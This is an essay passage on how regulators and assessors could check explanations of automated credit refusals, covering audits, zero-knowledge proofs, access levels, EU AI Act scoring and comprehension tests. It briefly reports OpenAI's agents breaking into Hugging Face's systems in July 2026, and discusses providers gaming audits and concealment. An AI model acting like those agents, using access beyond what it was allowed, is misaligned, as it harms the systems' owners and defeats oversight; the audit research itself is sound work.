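Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the company's explanations and test the model directly, for instance by comparing approval rates between groups. This is good advice for an examiner looking for discrimination. It does not help an applicant who can't query the model, and she could not learn from approval rates that the lender has her address wrong.

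### Fixing the procedure in advance

One remedy is for a regulator to prescribe the method, settings and reference group, or for the company to publish them before it receives any applications. The American commentary on scorecards partly does this by describing two acceptable calculations. A lender bound to one procedure could no longer compute several explanations of a refusal and send the most convenient one.

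Even a fixed explanation method gives different explanations for different models, and many models perform about equally well. On data about diabetes patients, Bordt and colleagues found that a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each model. In a similar test on the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations for one model also worked for another that had reached the same decision. A company could therefore choose among equally accurate models partly for the explanations they produce, and an examiner would struggle to show that the choice was improper. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which researchers deliberately produced misleading explanations under realistic conditions.

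Fixing the procedure in advance is still a considerable improvement. If the company must also fix its model, it can't tailor either to a particular complaint. But someone has to check that it used the model and procedure it announced.

### What applicants can learn by pooling explanations

A consumer organisation could collect the decisions and explanations that thousands of applicants received, and check whether the explanations match the model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines how many it would need. The paper treats an explanation as a region of similar applicants together with a simple rule that should reproduce the model's decisions there. For example, a lender might write, "We refuse applicants who earn less than £20,000 and have less than two years of credit history." The organisation can test this rule by finding other applicants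 in the same region and counting how many received a decision that contradicts it.

An explanation fails if its rule is wrong for at least a share γ of the applicants in its region, and the organisation wants to estimate how many explanations fail. Let λ be the share of all applicants who fall within the smallest region. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an auditing procedure that succeeds with a sample of about:

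1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

Here ε₁ is the relative error the organisation tolerates in γ, and ε₂ is the error it tolerates in its estimate. The number of applicants grows in proportion to 1/λ, and no other procedure can do much better. For any auditor, there are a model and a set of explanations for which too small a sample gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time. The sample size needed to avoid this also grows almost in proportion to 1/λ, because letters from smaller regions are rarer. If a region contains one applicant in 1,000, about ten of 10,000 letters will come from it, but if it contains one in a million, the organisation needs ten million letters to find ten.

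The region an explanation covers can become tiny when a model uses many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a dataset with d features whose points lie on three concentric spheres. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear rule either misclassifies at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. That limit is one person in 81 with five features and less than one in a billion with twenty. Real credit data may be easier to explain. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that outsiders can audit explanations from Anchors, which looks for large regions where the decision stays the same, when the data have few features. Their result does not cover SHAP values, which come with no region or rule to test.

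These bounds assume the auditor sees a random sample of applicants. A regulator who could submit invented applications could place them all in one region. If the company disclosed the region, about 400 realistic applications would be enough to estimate a rule's error rate to within five percentage points.

The answers must also come from the model that serves real customers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes hiding from the company which queries the auditor is examining, so that the company can pass reliably only by improving its answers across the whole set of possible queries. The proposal concerns fairness between groups, but the same precaution would help an auditor of explanations.

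### Proving that the company ran the procedure

Yadav and colleagues designed ExpProof so that a company can prove it followed a stated procedure without revealing its model. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. For a bank that explains its decisions with LIME, it works as follows:

1. Before receiving applications, the bank publishes a commitment to its model's weights. This is a string of characters that does not reveal the weights but ties the bank to them. The network's layout is public, and the bank either publishes LIME's settings or commits to them too.
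2. The applicant sends her data and a random number. The bank combines her number with one it committed to earlier, and the result determines which altered copies of her record LIME will use. Neither side can pick the copies.
3. The bank returns its decision, the explanation and a proof. The proof covers the selection of the copies, the committed model's output for each one, the importance LIME gives each copy, and the simple model that LIME fits to them. For the fit, the bank proves only that it is very close to the best possible one, which is cheaper than proving every step of the calculation.
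4. The applicant's software checks the proof against the published commitment. A false claim has a negligible chance of passing.

Yadav and colleagues tested this on three datasets with 14 to 23 features, using neural networks with two layers of 16 units and 300 altered copies for each explanation. With one exception, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors and 256 GB of memory. The exception was a version of LIME that first searches for a nearby record with the opposite decision, which took 4.85 minutes per proof but can give a more meaningful explanation to someone far from the threshold. Checking a proof took at most 0.12 seconds, and the proofs were no larger than 13 kilobytes. One efficient version of LIME needed 1.17 minutes per proof, so proving the explanations for 10,000 refusals would occupy such a server for about eight days. The researchers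 also had to round the networks' weights, which lowered accuracy by about 1%. Larger models would take more computation, because the proof has to cover every run of the model.

The applicant learns that the bank ran LIME correctly on the committed model, but not that LIME's explanation is faithful or useful. Yadav and colleagues measured faithfulness separately, by checking how often LIME's simple model agreed with the model it was explaining on 1,000 nearby records. The proof the applicant receives includes no such check. The bank could also have committed to a model it designed to produce innocuous explanations, and ruling this out would take a further proof about how the bank trained the model. The protocol also assumes that the applicant supplies her own data. A credit agency scores people from its own records, so she would have to see those records to discover a wrong address.

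A bank could use the same cryptography to prove that the committed model refuses an applicant at her actual income and approves her at £45,000. This would be more informative, and the bank would have to prove only two runs of the model instead of about 300. The applicant would then have a proven fact about the model, although the bank would still have chosen which fact to prove.

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) presents a protocol for checking results in a related field. Data attribution estimates how a model's prediction would change if its developer had trained it on different data. Someone with little computing power can use the protocol to check that a company's estimates are good by retraining the model a limited number of times. The number of retrainings grows as 1/ε² for an error tolerance ε, but does not depend on the size of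 the dataset. This check works because retraining gives the right answer to compare against. There is no similar way to find the "main reason" for a refusal until someone defines that term.

### What each kind of access lets an outsider check

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) compare three kinds of access: querying a system, examining its weights and internal activity, and examining code, training data and company records. They argue that queries alone can mislead, partly because a company that knows the tests can change its model's answers to them without correcting the underlying flaw. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query access as the necessary minimum because queries provide concrete evidence of how the system behaves. These views are compatible, since the access an outsider needs depends on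 what the company claims.

| Company's claim | Queries | Weights | Supervised on-site access to weights, code and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We would have approved you at £45,000" | Yes, if the real model answers | Yes, if they are the real model's | Yes |
| "Mother tongue never changes a score" | Can disprove but not prove | Can prove, if a verifier finishes | Can prove, and confirm the model is in use |
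| "We used this reference group for SHAP" | Only with the reference data | Only with the reference data | Yes |
| "This is the model that refused you" | No | No | Yes, if the records are reliable |
| "We did not pick the method to suit the result" | No | No | Partly, from dated records and interviews |

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured the value of access by training small neural networks to act as auditors. When the auditors estimated the gap in average predictions between two groups, more queries reduced their error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor's network was reasonably large, while access to the audited model's internal activity reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs.

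When a simulated company answered a query with the model's output for another record, an auditor who saw only yes-or-no decisions detected the false answer no better than chance, however many queries the auditor made. Access to raw scores and the model's internal activity raised the auditor's probability of ranking a false answer as more suspicious than an honest one from 50% to roughly 69% on average. The models had only five inputs, so the exact figures may not carry over to a real lender.

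Even full access to a model doesn't guarantee that the company is honest about it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the most capable AI systems. At the lowest level, auditors query the system for a few weeks, largely accept the company's statements as true and cannot detect intentional concealment. At the next level, they also check that the model they examined is the one in use. Only the highest level is meant to rule out significant deception, and Brundage and colleagues don't consider the top two levels feasible yet.

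On-site access can also be limited. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Ordinary query access would have been more useful for checking some of the claims in the table.

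### Trade secrets

Companies resist giving outsiders access partly because they fear losing trade secrets. The fear has some basis, since outsiders can sometimes use even ordinary queries to copy a model or extract its training data. Casper and colleagues suggest keeping the model's weights on the company's servers while auditors test it remotely, or having auditors work in a secure room at the company. They also recommend adopting confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules from financial auditing. In their view, employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit employees.

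The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar approach in the Dun & Bradstreet case. The company must show the information it claims is secret to the authority or court, but not necessarily to the customer. The same procedure applies to protected data about third parties, which matters for checking explanations because the reference group for a SHAP value may consist of other customers' records. An authority that obtained those records and the model could recompute the explanation, even if the customer never saw either.

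Secrecy is not an absolute bar under the GDPR to checking a company's explanation of a neural network, but the authority would need the code, settings and reference data, and staff able to use them. Bordt and colleagues warn that such an examination could take considerable resources, and that even an examiner with complete access can't determine which of several consistent explanations is correct. The authority could establish that the company had applied its chosen method properly, but it would need a legal rule or an agreed standard to decide whether that method was acceptable.

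## Turning a legal demand into a test with a pass mark

An authority that has reproduced a company's explanation still has to decide whether it is good enough. Article 86 of the AI Act requires explanations to be "clear and meaningful" but sets no numerical threshold for either. In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) applied the Act to a system that helps hospitals decide which patients can leave intensive care. They similarly found that the Act sets obligations without concrete technical requirements, and that it concentrates on providers and deployers rather than on the people who use the system. They add that explanation methods can't fulfil all these obligations alone, because compliance also requires standards, risk management and legal assessment.

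The phrase is easier to test in two parts. An explanation is clear if its readers can correctly work out what it implies about the decision. It is meaningful if it helps them do what the right is meant to enable, such as noticing and contesting a mistake. A tester can measure both with a group of readers. The measurements can't determine how many readers must succeed, so someone has to decide that.

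### Scoring methods against the articles

Sovrano and colleagues tried to turn the Act's articles into scores for explanation methods. They started from 30 surveys covering over 100 methods and concentrated on the methods that at least ten of the surveys cited. The ten methods they scored include SHAP; LIME; Anchors, which finds short if-then rules; DiCE, which searches for counterfactuals; partial dependence plots (PDPs), which show how the average output changes with one feature; and RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP values to extract rules from a model.

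Each method received a rating from 1 ("not exhibited") to 5 ("fully exhibited") on seven properties. Three concern faithfulness, two concern robustness, and two concern how brief or detailed the explanation is. A legal expert on the team then worked out which properties each article requires. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5.

For Article 86, the ratings of SHAP and Anchors were:

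| Property | Weight | SHAP | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes only features that mattered | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Omits no feature that mattered | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Stable | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Hard to manipulate | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Uses few features | 1 | 3 | 5 |

To get a score, one divides each rating by 5, takes the weighted average within each of the three groups, and then averages the groups. SHAP gets 1.00 for faithfulness, 0.80 for robustness and 0.60 for brevity, so its score is 0.80. Anchors gets 0.70, 0.33 and 1.00, which average 0.68.

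Before any scoring, a filter removes methods that work at the wrong scope or time. Article 86 calls for an explanation of one decision after it has happened, which excludes PDPs because they describe the whole model. Article 11 calls for documentation of the whole model before sale, which excludes LIME, Anchors and DiCE because they need a particular case to explain. SHAP can do both, and it came first overall for every provision:

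| Provision | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | PDP, 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | PDP, 0.70 |

Anchors came second for Article 86 even though it got the lowest possible rating for stability, which Sovrano and colleagues treat as mandatory. The formula averages the ratings, so a very high rating on one requirement can offset a failure on another. A court would be unlikely to accept that an unstable explanation was lawful because it was short.

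A stricter rule would set a minimum rating for every mandatory property. If the minimum is 3, only SHAP and RuleSHAP pass for Article 86. If it is 4, no method passes, because SHAP has a 3 for brevity and RuleSHAP has a 3 for stability. With the same ratings, whether any method complies depends on the pass mark. Sovrano and colleagues expect legal and technical teams to agree on such minimums, but they don't propose any.

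When Sovrano and colleagues moved the legal weights up or down by as much as 0.2, the ranking never changed. They did not vary the ratings, which are the weaker part. For Article 11, lowering SHAP's rating for including only relevant features from 5 to 4 would bring SHAP level with RuleSHAP at 0.73. Lowering its rating for omissions to 4 as well would put RuleSHAP first. These changes would be easy to defend, because the two 5s are for exact SHAP values. Lenders with hundreds of features have to use approximations, which Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge can be less faithful.

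The researchers revised every rating that ChatGPT drafted, so its role worries me less than it might. A bigger problem is that another team could read the same literature and reach different numbers. The researchers settled their disagreements by rereading the sources together, but they don't report how often they disagreed. The ratings are also relative, so SHAP's 5 means only that it did better than alternatives such as LIME, and it could still have serious faults. For the same reason, a regulator couldn't sensibly set 0.75 as the pass mark.

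Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't prove compliance. Their list of the properties each article requires would probably be more useful to an assessor, because it shows which measurements to ask for.

### Testing the tools that lenders use

Ratings drawn from the literature cannot show how a tool performs on a lender's own model. In a 2022 circular, since withdrawn, the CFPB told American lenders to validate the accuracy of the methods they used to explain complex models, but it did not say how. Blattner and Spiess (2023) tested some ways to do this in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. They worked with FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation whose funders for the project included JPMorgan Chase.

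The researchers trained models to predict credit card default, using national credit bureau records on people who applied for cards in 2011 and 2012. Two simple models used 44 features each, and two complex ones used 652. The researchers then selected 3,000 applicants whose predicted risk of default was above 10% and treated them as refused. For each refusal, five technology companies and four open-source tools each identified four features that had driven the decision.

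Nobody knew the true reasons, so Blattner and Spiess compared the tools with features picked at random. In their first test, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named features. If the model accepted this "nearest neighbour", something other than those four features must have mattered. In their second test, they improved the four features, within the range found in the data, and counted how many applicants the model then approved.

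| Test | SHAP | LIME | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models: neighbours accepted (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Complex models: approved after improvement (higher is better) | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Logistic regression: neighbours accepted | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Logistic regression: approved after improvement | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The SHAP figures are averages for four tools that picked the features with the largest positive values, which raised the predicted risk most. Two other SHAP tools ignored the sign, so they could name a feature that had counted in the applicant's favour. On the complex models, the worse of these two had 24% of neighbours accepted, compared with 6% for the worst of the other four. "We use SHAP" is therefore too vague for an assessor to approve.

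LIME did badly on the complex models, where it beat random features in only 56% of the comparisons in the second test. On the logistic regression it did better than SHAP in that test, probably because LIME fits a linear approximation and a logistic regression is already close to linear. A tool that passes on one model may fail on another, so an assessor needs results for the lender's own model. Beating random features is a sensible but very low minimum for any tool.

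The tools were only moderately consistent. On the complex models, two tools from the better SHAP group agreed on an average of 1.8 of four features. Agreement rose to 2.25 when the researchers grouped features by description, such as by treating different measures of late payment as one. Lenders usually group features in a similar way when they write to applicants, so some of the disagreement would not appear in the letters.

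The results were much worse when Blattner and Spiess asked companies how refused applicants could get approved. The companies had to propose changes, ideally no more than four, that an applicant could plausibly make within a year. On average, the proposed changes won approval for 80% of applicants under the logistic regression, compared with 36% and 27% under the two complex models. One tool reached 98% on a complex model, but it needed an average of 235 changes per applicant, too many to list in a letter. Another reached 100% on the logistic regression with four changes per applicant, but about half of those changes were larger than any one-year change in the data.

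The features given as reasons for a refusal also mostly differed from those that would have to change to reverse it. For the complex models, the two lists typically shared one feature, and for over a third of applicants they shared none. When two companies proposed changes for the same applicant, their proposals usually had nothing in common.

These results are now of limited use for judging particular products. The models were less tuned than a bank's would be, and many of the 3,000 applicants were far from the approval threshold, which makes any path to approval look harder. The credit bureau also hid the names of some features, so the companies could not translate their findings into the reasons that appear in a notice, and no consumer read one. The design is still useful, because an assessor could run both tests on a current model without knowing the true reasons for any refusal.

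Later researchers took up the finding about approval. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) describes the problem as "reasons without recourse", where a notice lists important features but changing them does not lead to approval. It proposes scoring each feature by how often a change to it would work:

responsiveness = share of permitted changes to the feature that lead to approval

In one of its examples, only the applicant's monthly income and whether she had multiple credit lines could get her approved, and the responsiveness scores identified exactly those two features. The method can also flag decisions that are difficult or impossible to change.

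I don't think these scores should replace the usual reasons. A late payment from last year may have caused the refusal, but the applicant can't undo it, so it would score zero and drop out of the letter. If she actually paid on time, she needs to see the reason in the letter to correct the error. Helping applicants correct errors and helping them improve their chances are both reasonable aims for a notice, and a lender that wants to do both may have to give two lists.

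### Measuring what people understand

A lender's letter can confuse most applicants even if the lender can prove that every sentence in it is true of the model. To find out whether applicants understand the letter, the lender has to test it on people. Three kinds of task seem useful for this.

The test from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* can be applied to a refusal letter as a prediction task. Readers predict whether the lender would approve each of several altered versions of the application, and a control group makes the same predictions without seeing the explanation.

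gain = share of correct predictions with the explanation − share without it

The tester should choose the altered applications so that the lender approves about half of them. If the lender refuses 80%, someone can score 80% by answering "refused" every time, without understanding the decisions.

In a change task, readers choose a change they think would win approval, and the tester reruns the model with that change to see whether they are right. This comes closer to what an applicant wants to know. However, if no realistic change would work, the result would unfairly count against the letter, so the tester has to leave such cases out or accept "nothing would help" as a correct answer.

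In an error task, some of the refusals contain a planted mistake, and readers decide which refusals to challenge. The tester has to count challenges to correct refusals as well as to wrong ones:

discrimination = share of wrong refusals challenged − share of correct refusals challenged

Suppose readers of letter A challenge 60% of wrong refusals and 20% of correct ones, while readers of letter B challenge 80% of wrong refusals and 40% of correct ones. Discrimination, the difference between the two rates, is 40 percentage points for both letters. Letter B's readers are more willing to challenge a refusal but no better at telling whether it is wrong.

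The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, used an error task in an online experiment reported in *Credit where credit is due* (2025). Participants saw credit decisions with different kinds of explanation. Some decisions were wrong because the algorithm had incorrect data, and others because its logic was flawed. The FCA found that the kind of explanation significantly affected how well people judged the decisions, but the effect depended on the type of error.

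AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary by an Australian finance industry body, reports that listing the data the algorithm used made it harder for people to spot incorrect data but unexpectedly helped them challenge flawed logic. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes research note on role of AI in credit decisions* (2025) adds that consumers welcomed extra information about how the algorithm worked and felt more confident about disagreeing with it. Someone who had only asked participants whether the explanation helped would have concluded that more information was better, and would have missed that it made incorrect data harder to spot.

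This is awkward for European law. The Court of Justice wants people to understand which of their data a company used, partly so that they can contest the result, and a list of the data is the obvious way to tell them. I would be cautious about drawing a firm conclusion from one experiment, since people may check their own credit file more carefully than a case on a screen. But the experiment is a good reason to test a letter on both types of error before sending it.

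The FCA's planning also shows why a pass mark should be relative to a baseline. Its *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports a pre-test in which the baseline rate of correct judgements was 87.5%. If a regulator had required 85% of judgements to be correct, a letter could have passed without helping anyone. The FCA planned the main experiment more conservatively because its cases were more complex. With a fixed percentage, a lender could also pass by choosing easy cases.

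Familiarity with a figure is also a poor guide to whether people understand it. In a separate experiment on the cost of credit, the FCA found that participants poorly understood the annual percentage rate (APR), a standard measure of the cost of borrowing. Many relied on it anyway, assuming that a lower APR means a lower total cost, which is often untrue. For example, borrowing £1,000 for one year at 20% costs £200 in interest, while borrowing it for three years at 10% and repaying everything at the end costs £331.

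These tests do not have to be very large. Suppose 60% of people judge a case correctly without the explanation. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about 350 people in each group. Allowing for three main comparisons, as the FCA did, raises that to about 470. A lender would need to run the test once for each type of letter rather than for each applicant.

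### A protocol for one refused loan

This table lists the checks described so far in order, as they would apply to a single refusal. No law sets the pass marks, which illustrate what somebody would have to decide.

| Step | Possible pass mark | Who could set it | What a pass leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the model, method and comparison group in advance | An assessor who reruns the method gets the same reasons | The regulator | That the comparison group is a fair one |
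| 2. Check faithfulness | Resetting the named factors closes at least 70% of the score gap | A standards body, if the regulator approves | That the unnamed factors are lawful or unimportant |
| 3. Check stability | At least 95 of 100 nearly identical records give the same main reason | A standards body | That the reason is true |
| 4. Change the named factors and rerun the model | Every change that the lender recommends leads to approval | Legislators, who must decide whether lenders owe such advice | That the lender will still use this model when she reapplies |
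| 5. Test recipients' understanding | Discrimination is at least 10 points higher than in a control group | The regulator, after hearing from lenders and consumers | That this applicant understood her letter |

Suppose a lender's model gives applicants risk points and refuses anyone with more than 50. One applicant has 62. She is using 90% of her credit limit, she made a late payment eight months ago, and her credit history is short.

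For the first step, the lender has told the regulator in advance that it will calculate exact SHAP values in risk points, compare each refused applicant with those who narrowly passed, and name three reasons. The people who narrowly passed have 48 points on average, so the gap to explain is 14 points. SHAP attributes 6 points to her credit use, 4 to the late payment, 2 to her short history and 2 to everything else. An assessor with the model and the reference data can repeat this calculation and should accept only an exact match, apart from rounding. If the method uses random sampling, the lender must also record the random numbers.

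To check faithfulness, the assessor resets the three named factors together to values typical of the comparison group. The applicant's score falls from 62 to 51, closing 79% of the gap. This fall is smaller than the 12 points that SHAP attributed to the factors because some of them interact. Following Blattner and Spiess, the assessor should also compare the named factors with other sets of three. A model with 20 factors has 1,140 such sets, so a computer can try them all, and the regulator might require the lender's set to be among the best 57, the top 5%.

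A pass mark of 70% lets the lender leave almost a third of the gap unexplained. That part may be harmless because it consists of many tiny effects, but it could also be the effect of her address acting as a proxy for her mother tongue. An assessor concerned about discrimination has to test for it separately, regardless of what the lender writes in the letter.

For the stability check, the assessor makes trivial changes to her record, such as adding £20 to her income, and keeps 100 altered records whose scores stay within one point of hers. The explanation lists credit use first for 97 of them, so it passes. Software that printed "credit use" on every letter would score 100 out of 100, whatever the real reason for each decision. Stability is therefore worth checking only alongside faithfulness, and a regulator that can check only one should check faithfulness.

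The fourth step is the most likely to embarrass the lender. Credit use is the main reason for the applicant's refusal, so she might assume that paying down her cards will get her the loan. The assessor lowers her credit use from 90% to 40% and reruns the model. Her score is then 55, and the lender would still refuse her. If she also waits until the late payment is more than a year old, her score drops to 51, still one point too high for approval. Her credit history will also be longer by then, and including that lowers her score to 49.

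The result therefore depends on whether the assessor accounts for her credit history growing while she waits. Blattner and Spiess warn that their own tests have this problem, because when one feature improves, some others improve with it and others get worse. For example, she might pay off her cards with a personal loan, and the new debt could raise her score again. They also note that lenders refuse some people under rules outside the model, such as a ban on lending to anyone with a recorded bankruptcy. The assessor should rerun the whole decision, including those rules.

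I would set the mark for this step at 100%. If a lender tells someone that a change would have got her the loan, it can easily check this before posting the letter, so it has no excuse for being wrong. The letter should also make plain that the statement is about today's model and is not a promise about next year's. Regulation B does not require the lender to recommend a change, and for some applicants no realistic change exists.

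The fifth step is to test the type of letter, preferably on people who resemble the lender's refused applicants. Half of them get the explanation and half get a bare refusal, and in each group some cases contain wrong data and others faulty logic. The lender should report results for the two types of error separately, because the FCA's participants got better at spotting one and worse at spotting the other. A letter that passes has helped readers on average, but this applicant may still have misread hers, so the lender needs someone who can answer her questions.

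### Who should decide how much is enough

A regulator can set these marks by prescribing the wording, as the CFPB does with its sample forms, or by prescribing the result and letting lenders write and test their own letters. Prescribed wording makes letters easier to check and to compare across lenders. Prescribing the result is closer to Britain's Consumer Duty, which judges financial firms by the outcomes for their customers. I prefer this approach for complicated models, because nobody yet knows which wording works best, but only if the regulator or someone independent chooses the test cases.

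It must also specify whose understanding counts. Sovrano and colleagues point out that the law may address explanations to a category, such as the average customer, without tailoring them to each person. Suppose a quarter of a letter's readers are not native speakers. If 80% of native speakers and 40% of the others understand the letter, 70% of all readers do, and the letter meets an overall pass mark of 70%. A separate minimum for each group would stop it, but it would require a larger experiment and perhaps a longer letter that native speakers like less.

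Even the choice of measure involves a judgement about whose burdens matter. In the example of letters A and B, suppose that 50 of every 1,000 refusals are wrong. With letter A, applicants challenge 30 of the wrong refusals and 190 of the correct ones. With letter B, they challenge 40 and 380. The letters have the same discrimination, so a regulator that looked only at this measure would rate them equally. But letter B uncovers ten more wrong refusals and produces 190 more unsuccessful challenges, or 19 for each extra mistake found.

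If reviewing a complaint costs £15, the 200 extra complaints cost the lender £3,000, or £300 for each extra mistake found. That seems cheap to me if the loan was for a car that someone needed to get to work, and expensive if it was for a €10-a-month phone contract. The lender pays for the reviews, but applicants are the ones harmed when nobody finds a mistake, which is a good reason not to let the lender choose between the letters by itself.

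## What safety standards and assessors ask for

Lenders benefit from lenient pass marks, and legislators rarely write numbers into laws about technology. European product law leaves many such details to standards bodies, where experts from companies, universities and public authorities agree on technical requirements. So far these bodies have written much more about the documents a provider must keep than about how to tell whether an explanation is correct.

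### How a standard turns a duty into evidence

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards lists ten areas in which it has asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act. The areas include logging, transparency, human oversight and conformity assessment. Explainability is not one of them, so any requirements about it have to go into a standard on another topic.

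Once the European Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it benefit from a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that a system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. The presumption applies only to those requirements, and an annex to each cited standard matches the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses. Providers may also demonstrate compliance without following the standards, but this usually takes more work.

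The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. CEN's draft on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework*, repeats this duty and also requires the provider to assess what could go wrong. If the provider finds that a possible harm would be irreversible, it must keep the logs long enough for people to identify the harm and trace its cause.

Suppose a lender's mistaken refusal could cause a family to lose the house they had agreed to buy, and a complaint might take two years to reach a regulator. An assessor can check how long the system keeps its logs, and should fail a system that deletes them after six months. The vague duty to keep records has become a specific retention period that anyone can check. But the provider decides which harms are irreversible and how long they take to discover, so the assessor has to examine those judgments too.

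Under the same draft's definition of traceability, logs must let an authority reconstruct enough of the system's behaviour to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This would help with explanations, because reliable logs could confirm which model refused an applicant, something an outsider can't learn from queries or weights alone. However, explaining a decision to the person affected is not among the draft's stated purposes for logging, which are detecting risks and major changes, monitoring the system after sale, helping deployers supervise it, and meeting special rules for remote biometric identification.

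### Vocabulary and guides

Some standards only define terms. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 12792 in 2025. According to a reseller's summary of ISO/IEC (2025), the standard provides a consistent vocabulary for disclosures about AI systems, not steps to follow. An assessor could use it to check that two providers mean the same thing by "intended use", but not to check whether their explanations are true.

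ISO and IEC also published ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability and interpretability, in 2025. As its full title indicates, it covers objectives and approaches. This helps a provider choose a method, but an assessor needs to know how well the chosen method must perform. The entry for a 2023 guide to explainability in AI Standards Hub's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the guide as a basis for formulating specific requirements and adds that it "is not a requirements specification".

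Official bodies define "explainability" and "interpretability" differently. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings produced it. They point out that NIST, the American standards agency, uses the two words the other way round. A bank's list of reasons for a model's output could therefore meet NIST's definition of interpretability but not the BIS paper's. An assessor would do better to ignore both words and ask what the bank is claiming about its model.

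### What ETSI requires

ETSI, a European standards body that works mainly on telecommunications, has gone further with a technical specification that contains mandatory requirements, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025). The specification uses "explicability" as a synonym for explainability and compares it to a pupil showing their working.

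Every system's documentation must contain:

- a statement of the system's purpose and the part AI plays in it
- the sources of its data, and how the company verifies that they are authentic
- the purpose of each data source
- the party liable for correcting errors in each element of the system.

A description of how the company checks its data quality is only "strongly recommended". This is strange for lending, where many complaints are about wrong data. But the duty to name a liable party should help, because an applicant with the wrong address on file needs to know who can correct it.

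ETSI wants a layperson to be able to understand this documentation and, in simple cases, test the system. In its example, the owner of a camera that identifies animals in a garden at night can get a dog to walk past, then check whether the camera mislabels a deer, which it was never trained to recognise, as an animal it knows. Someone refused a loan can't run such a simple test, because she has only one credit file and can't change it at will.

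The clause headed "Evidence requirements for explicability" consists mainly of two questions: how the company processes data between acquiring and curating it, and which metrics determine how the system's learning or weighting of data changes. A lender might answer that it removes duplicate records and adjusts the weights to reduce prediction errors. Both answers could be accurate and complete without explaining to an assessor why the lender refused any particular loan.

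ETSI also recognises that recording every decision in detail could overload a fast system. It therefore requires the documentation to identify which events the system logs. Each log entry must contain enough to identify what triggered the event, and should also include the time, the software versions and the data involved. ETSI's stated goal is to make the rationale for a decision clear, but it provides no way to measure clarity. It mentions several interpretability methods and says the choice depends on the use, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether the chosen method is faithful.

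ETSI does require one kind of measurement. The designer must publish the system's expected accuracy, preferably as precision and recall:

- Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)
- Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

ETSI illustrates precision and recall with a photograph of twelve dogs and ten cats. The system labels eight of the animals as dogs, but three of those are cats. Its precision is 5/8, or 62.5%, and its recall is 5/12, or about 42%. Both figures measure only the system's answers, so they would be the same whether it recognised dogs by their ears or by the colour of the lawn.

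ETSI notes that these measures are reliable only when the tester already knows the right answers, but a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

A tester could apply the same formulas to explanations. Suppose the tester knows that five factors each lowered an applicant's score by a meaningful amount, and the lender's letter names four factors, including three of those five. The letter's precision is 3/4, or 75%, and its recall is 3/5, or 60%. These figures measure the first two parts of faithfulness, but a tester usually knows the true reasons only for a model built for the purpose.

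### Where the European standards stand

CEN and CENELEC have repeatedly reorganised prEN 18229, the draft most relevant to explanations. An older catalogue entry from ISS, Serbia's standards institute, put logging, transparency and human oversight in one part. In March 2026, a newer ISS entry, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), still combined transparency and human oversight, but not logging. Each of the three subjects now has its own part.

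| Standard | Status | What it offers an assessor of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | Cited in October 2026 | Evidence that the provider has suitable procedures |
| prEN 18229-1, logging | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 | Records of how the system behaved |
| prEN 18229-2, transparency | Under development in July 2026 | Possibly requirements for information given to deployers |
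| prEN 18229-3, human oversight | Draft open for comment until 7 October 2026 | Possibly requirements for overseers' understanding |
| prEN 18285, conformity assessment | Under development in July 2026 | Possibly a common procedure for assessments |

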